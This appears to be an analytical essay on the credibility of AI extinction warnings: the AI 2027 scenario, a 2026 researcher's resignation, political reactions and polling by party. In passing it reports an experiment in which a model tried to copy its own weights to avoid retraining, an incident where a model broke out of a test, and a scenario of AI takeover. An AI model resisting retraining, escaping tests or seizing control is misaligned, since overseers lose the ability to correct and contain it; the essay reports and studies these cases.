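In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop. In it, AI systems overtake the best human programmers in early 2027, speed up AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, the leading companies keep racing and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other, they slow down and people survive.

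Anyone who remembers AI 2027 as a prediction that AI will kill everyone in 2027 has the wrong year and has forgotten one of the endings. But the title encouraged the mistake. The authors later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for the central events, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year. Her median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%.

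Writing a scenario around the most likely year is reasonable, but putting that year in the title is selective emphasis, because most readers will take it as the date the authors expect.

In late 2025 the authors revised their forecasts and moved the full automation of programming back by a few years. By January 2026, Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on superintelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance on it arriving after 2195. His co-author Eli Lifland's equivalent dates were 2028 and 2165. They deserve credit for publishing the change, which Ehrlich never did when he moved his predicted famines from one decade to the next. But Kokotajlo's 168-year range is almost impossible to refute, and far more people will remember the title "AI 2027" than will see the range.

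It is too early to call the scenario a false alarm, since 2027 hasn't started. Some of its less dramatic elements have already happened in some form. In the story, a company keeps a powerful new model for its own use, citing the danger. In 2026 Anthropic voluntarily withheld a model called Mythos, and in June, after a later version had come out, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to it. In the Hugging Face incident, a model broke out of a test. In October, *Le Monde* quoted a mathematician who said that OpenAI had "annihilated my field of research". None of this shows that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or that it would kill anyone, but a reader who took the story seriously in April 2025 would have been better prepared for the following year than one who dismissed it all as science fiction.

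### The argument over hedging

Advocates have worried about their own credibility at least since the 2023 letters. Soon after the letters appeared, a researcher in the field warned colleagues that the campaign might have succeeded too early. He argued that if dangerous AI was still decades away, people would look back in 2028 and remember that "everyone agreed AI was going to make us all extinct". They would be hardest to persuade just as the real danger began. He recommended telling the public that nobody knew when such AI would arrive.

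Some colleagues replied that nobody would think the concern silly, because AI would keep improving in the meantime. Another thought that this improvement would discredit the concern, because people would use AI every day, benefit from it, find it harmless, and conclude that the doomsayers had tried to delay something wonderful. The first group was right that AI would stay impressive, but Roose's remark a year and a half later suggests that the other colleague's worry was also justified.

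The advocate who had asked for failed predictions drew a similar lesson in early 2025. She advised people to emphasize their uncertainty about dates and to present strict policies as protection against a possible catastrophe rather than a certain one. A campaigner objected that urgent political action is very hard to get if advocates hedge every message. He thought confident language would hurt advocates' credibility only with technical experts, and that the public and politicians mattered more. He also said that people shrug at a 10% chance of extinction, so he tells them his real estimate of about 90%. He accepted that if the world survives, people will accuse him of crying wolf.

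His argument is close to the one that critics wrongly attributed to Schneider, but if he really believes 90%, he is being candid when he says so, and his colleagues should object to his reasoning. Someone who believes 10% and follows his advice would be exaggerating strategically. His claim that only experts would notice also looks doubtful, since Roose was speaking to a general audience, and in the experiment on sea-level forecasts, ordinary Americans trusted scientists slightly more when the forecast included a range.

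The same group argued about a popular Twitter account that posts alarming news about AI. In December 2024, researchers published an experiment in which they told one of Anthropic's models that they would retrain it to behave badly, and in some versions the model tried to copy itself elsewhere. The account announced that Anthropic had caught the model trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and called this a clear sign "you and everyone you love might be dead soon". It didn't mention that the researchers had set up the situation. One of them complained that readers would think the model had tried to escape in the real world. A defender answered that every short summary omits context. Another reader compared the post to drugging a man until he became violent and then reporting only that he was dangerous.

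That comparison is a little unfair, because an experimenter who provokes bad behaviour does learn that the behaviour is possible. But the missing fact would have changed how worried most readers were, and the account's writers must have known that. Schneider's critics accused him of recommending this kind of selective emphasis, and the researcher who complained wished the writers would stop using it.

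Advocates have been less willing to say what would show they were wrong. An exception is the advocate who collected alleged false alarms. In early 2025 she thought superintelligence would probably arrive within ten years, and she wrote that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity had appeared by then, it would be fair to say the movement had cried wolf.

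## The AI extinction warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. By the following Monday, Donald Trump had called the alarm a hoax and compared it to climate change. Critics of climate science had decades to collect failed predictions and use them against the field, whereas the AI warnings met a political counterattack within a week. Pollsters had been asking Americans about AI for years, so there is some evidence on whether such warnings backfired and whether opinion split by party.

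### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he didn't accuse either company of faking it. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide by themselves whether to build such systems.

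The line that spread was Coxon's blunter claim that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He was describing other people's beliefs, and "could" is compatible with almost any probability. An engineer who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 60% could both agree with it. Coxon was more specific about what AI would be able to do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes his prediction that these systems will soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". People could later check whether those predictions came true, which would be impossible after extinction, but he gave no date beyond "soon".

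Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader at the company. Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more worried.

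Coxon's deadline falls around 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036. Someone who read both posts might easily confuse the two and conclude that there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2030. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years means only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

Even over ten years, Hubinger's estimate is high. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey put the chance of a less deadly catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, even assuming rapid progress in AI. But there is no sign that Hubinger stated more than he believed, and an employee who wanted to promote Anthropic as the safe choice would hardly have volunteered that it had no plan.

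Survival alone would be weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. Suppose a listener thinks his 10% and a critic's 0.1% are equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive in 2036, her confidence in Hubinger's figure should fall only from 50% to 47%.

Axios called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but said it seemed reckless not to take seriously people who work with models the public hasn't seen. Their access is a good reason to believe them about what the models can do, but a weaker reason to believe them about extinction, which also depends on how governments, armies and everyone else would respond.

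### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post soon had more than 115 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier warnings by people who left AI companies. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic in February 2026, and drew about 1 million views in two days. Geoffrey Hinton, far better known than any of them, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10–20% after he left Google in 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

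Coxon therefore reached a larger audience than more senior people who had said much the same thing, and he did so without stating a probability. This is some evidence against the view that a warning needs a higher probability to get attention.

Lichtenberg thinks the public was readier to listen because it had turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Several pollsters first found majority opposition to them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly wasn't a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both moved to pause or restrict construction.

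People who fear higher electricity bills have no particular reason to expect extinction, though they may be more willing to believe bad things about AI companies. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) offers an explanation closer to the subject of the warning. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, he compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which he thinks had dried out by September because of events such as the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He adds that "fear sells".

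Luck may also have mattered. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more people hear it. True and false claims can both spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. It doesn't measure his support either. Lichtenberg writes at one point of "over 100 million accounts", but one person can view a post several times, and many who saw this one thought it was nonsense.

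### The claim that the resignation was orchestrated

The huge response made some people suspicious. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, discussed it with his podcast co-hosts. They suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI (models anyone can download and run). Basu reports no evidence for this.

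The AI researcher Ben Goertzel alleges at greater length, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), that the resignation was part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". He made the allegation in a personal newsletter, not a news report, and he also says that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Lambert has the opposite impression of the publicity, and describes Coxon as "totally unaware of what was going to come".

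Coxon had anticipated the charge in his original post, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Gizmodo reports that when the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting", he told *Time* that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane" because the companies' own chief executives had said similar things in public.

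His sacrifice is decent evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't rule out every other motive. He became famous, and he still holds shares in OpenAI, which could gain value if talk of extinction makes the whole industry look powerful, as some critics believe it does. I think the better evidence is that he said things that made his story less dramatic, which someone exaggerating for effect would probably have left out. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and that he was worried about what racing would make it do later. He also complained of "excessive paranoia" inside the industry about OpenAI and China.

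Whether anyone planned the publicity matters less than the accusers suppose, because campaigners often coordinate and can do so while saying exactly what they believe. Neither Sacks nor Goertzel has produced a private statement in which Coxon gave lower odds.

### Trump's "hoax" posts

The first political reactions crossed party lines. Within about 48 hours, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

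On 14 September, Trump gave his supporters a much clearer signal in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. He called the fear of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax, described the safety panic as part of a "sick conspiracy", and blamed Democrats for stoking it. The only guardrail AI needs, he wrote, is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*.

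Trump put AI risk on a list of supposed hoaxes that included climate change, the investigation into his links with Russia and his two impeachments. Rode, who studied failed climate forecasts, had feared that one person's bad forecast could damage the credibility of others. Trump's comparison could persuade people without a bad forecast about AI, if they already thought experts had lied to them about something else.

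Trump also asked in his posts when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but it is at least as good a reason to believe them. Other critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation because it would protect them from smaller competitors, which would be an ordinary commercial motive and would answer Trump's question. But the same rules can't both protect the companies and ruin them. If Trump is right that strict rules would ruin them, sincere fear becomes a more likely reason for their requests.

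The hostility from Trump's circle predated the warnings. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Sacks blaming public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" ten months before Coxon resigned. Republicans who followed the issue closely could have learned their side's position well before September.

### Opinion before September 2026

On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Of these, 46% were very or somewhat concerned and 17% were not at all concerned. Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. When YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, 43% were concerned and 23% were not at all concerned.

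The two surveys fit the idea of a backfire better than most of the later evidence does. After a spring full of warnings from eminent people, slightly fewer Americans were worried, and the group with no worry at all had grown by six points, more than sampling error alone would explain. But the first survey was taken when the story was new, and by the second, people had used ChatGPT for almost a year without a disaster. Concern might have fallen further without the warnings. The surveys had no comparison group that had missed the warnings, so they can't show whether the warnings backfired.

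Republicans and Democrats had similar levels of general worry about AI in 2025. In June, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their share had dropped 9 points since 2023 while the Democratic share rose. In October, Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

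In the first half of 2026, Americans were uneasy about AI, but few treated it as urgent. In a YouGov survey (2026) that ended on 2 April, 54% said advances in AI made them feel cautious and 47% said they felt concerned. In June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) found that young adults' worry was still growing and their excitement had dropped.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In the survey, 27% of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue, only about 2% did both. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen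 of the other voters who named AI as a top issue. Because the percentages are rounded, the two groups may not differ at all in how often they prioritized AI.

This is a problem for the argument that exaggeration motivates people. Voters who call extinction "likely" already think it far more probable than the typical expert does, so raising the number further would achieve little. They may have answered without much thought, or they may believe nothing can be done, and a larger p(doom) wouldn't help in either case. They may need a policy that seems likely to work, or an event that makes the danger seem real.

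### The gap between liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

The liberals' rise is too large to be sampling error. Even if each survey had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error for the change would have been about 8 points. The conservatives' one-point drop could easily be chance. Some of the swing may come from people changing their political label. A worried moderate who starts to identify as a liberal raises the liberal figure without changing her mind about AI.

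Other polls used different questions and different groups, so their gaps aren't directly comparable.

| Pollster and date | Answer counted | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
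| YouGov, before September 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end humanity | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | Risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which put independents between the two parties at 45%. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans probably overstates their disagreement about extinction, because people can call AI's risks very serious out of fear for their jobs or electricity bills. The figure also leaves out milder worry. If another 30% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans called the risks "somewhat serious", the parties would differ by only four points on whether the risks were serious.

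The question about "a technology" has the opposite weakness. In that survey, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, slightly fewer than said the same of AI alone in 2023. Since AI is a technology, the broader question should have produced at least as much concern. But people often react more strongly to a named danger than to the category that contains it. If YouGov had asked about AI, it might have found more worry and a different gap.

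None of these questions measures how likely people think extinction is. Being very concerned about a 2% chance of extinction would be ordinary caution given the stakes, so the rise to 61% doesn't mean most liberals expect AI to kill everyone.

### Possible causes of the gap

The dates cast some doubt on the obvious explanation that Coxon alarmed liberals and Trump reassured conservatives. Judging by its place in the sequence of YouGov's articles, the comparison of liberals and conservatives appears to have been published between early and late September, so the interviews could have come before Coxon's post, between his post and Trump's, or after both. The Economist/YouGov poll did follow both posts, but ten days of argument can hardly explain a change that had been under way since at least 2025.

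The 9-point gap on the technology question also predates September. If the gap on AI was about the same size at the time, the events of September could explain at most 8 of the later 17 points. This limit is rough because one survey compared parties and the other compared ideologies.

Warnings may still have caused much of the liberals' rise over the three years. In the United States, liberals tend to trust scientists more than conservatives do, so a warning from an AI researcher should move them further. In Engagious's July focus groups, liberals found AI executives' warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not. But liberals also watched AI improve and heard about the Hugging Face incident, and the polls don't show how much they learned from events and how much from the people interpreting them.

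Trump could have contributed even though conservatives' views barely changed. Merkley and Stecula found that politicians can turn their opponents against a position as well as win their supporters over to it, so a liberal who sees Trump promote AI may become more suspicious of it. People may also worry more about a powerful technology when the other party is in charge of it. In Pew's figures, Republicans were more worried than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, but no longer were by the first summer of Trump's second term. Democrats similarly lost confidence in federal vaccine information after Trump returned to office.

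The backlash against data centres explains the split between liberals and conservatives less well. Governors of both parties responded to it, and a grievance that Republicans and Democrats share should raise worry in both groups. The backlash may, however, help explain why so many people noticed Coxon.

The steady figure for conservatives could hide two opposing effects. If warnings and events had raised conservatives' concern by 10 points, and signals from Trump and Sacks had lowered it by 11, polls would show only a fall from 45% to 44%. It is also possible that nothing much affected conservatives' opinions. The figures are evidence against a large backfire, in which warnings drove many conservatives from concern to disbelief, because some other influence would have had to push their concern back up by almost exactly the same amount.

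Worry about climate change split in much the same way after 2016. In both cases most of the change was on the left, so a loss of trust among conservatives can't explain either split.

These polls measure worry, which is a poor measure of trust. A conservative might stay worried about AI while deciding that Hubinger is a fraud, and a liberal might grow more worried because she distrusts AI companies, including the employees who warn about them. Pollsters could separate worry from trust by asking people how much they believe what AI researchers say about the risks, and repeating the question after each prominent warning. They would need to start before the next warning, and Coxon's case shows that they are likely to get little notice of it.

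### The White House accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after calling the alarm a hoax, Trump signed a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI in general.

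Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Coxon warned the public on 8 September, politicians reacted within two days, and three weeks later Trump, who had opposed regulation, signed an accord. But several causes other than Coxon's warning could also explain this sequence. The Hugging Face incident had already embarrassed OpenAI, more than 1,100 employees had asked for government action in July, and Axios reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had described AI as entering a frightening phase just days before Coxon resigned. Data centres had become a political liability, and the midterm elections were five weeks away when Trump signed. Some of the companies had been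 asking for rules for years.

The contents of the accord are weak evidence for Coxon's influence. His main complaint was that competition was pushing the companies towards systems they couldn't control. Safety teams and auditors may catch careless work, but they don't stop that competition, and Anthropic already had a safety team whose leader said it had no plan for superintelligence. Auditors come closer to addressing his other complaint, that private companies were making these decisions alone. Stronger evidence would be a draft of the accord that changed after 8 September, or testimony from its negotiators about what had changed their minds.

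Even proof that Coxon brought about the accord would not show that exaggeration works, because as far as anyone has established, he and Hubinger said what they believed. Any success they had would count in favour of candour.

The accord offers a test of how far Republicans take their views on AI from Trump. In mid-September he told them the danger was a hoax, and by the end of the month he had signed safety commitments with the companies he had accused of inventing the danger. If his signals matter more than the warnings, Republican concern about AI should have fallen after his posts and risen again after the accord, even among people who had never heard of Coxon.
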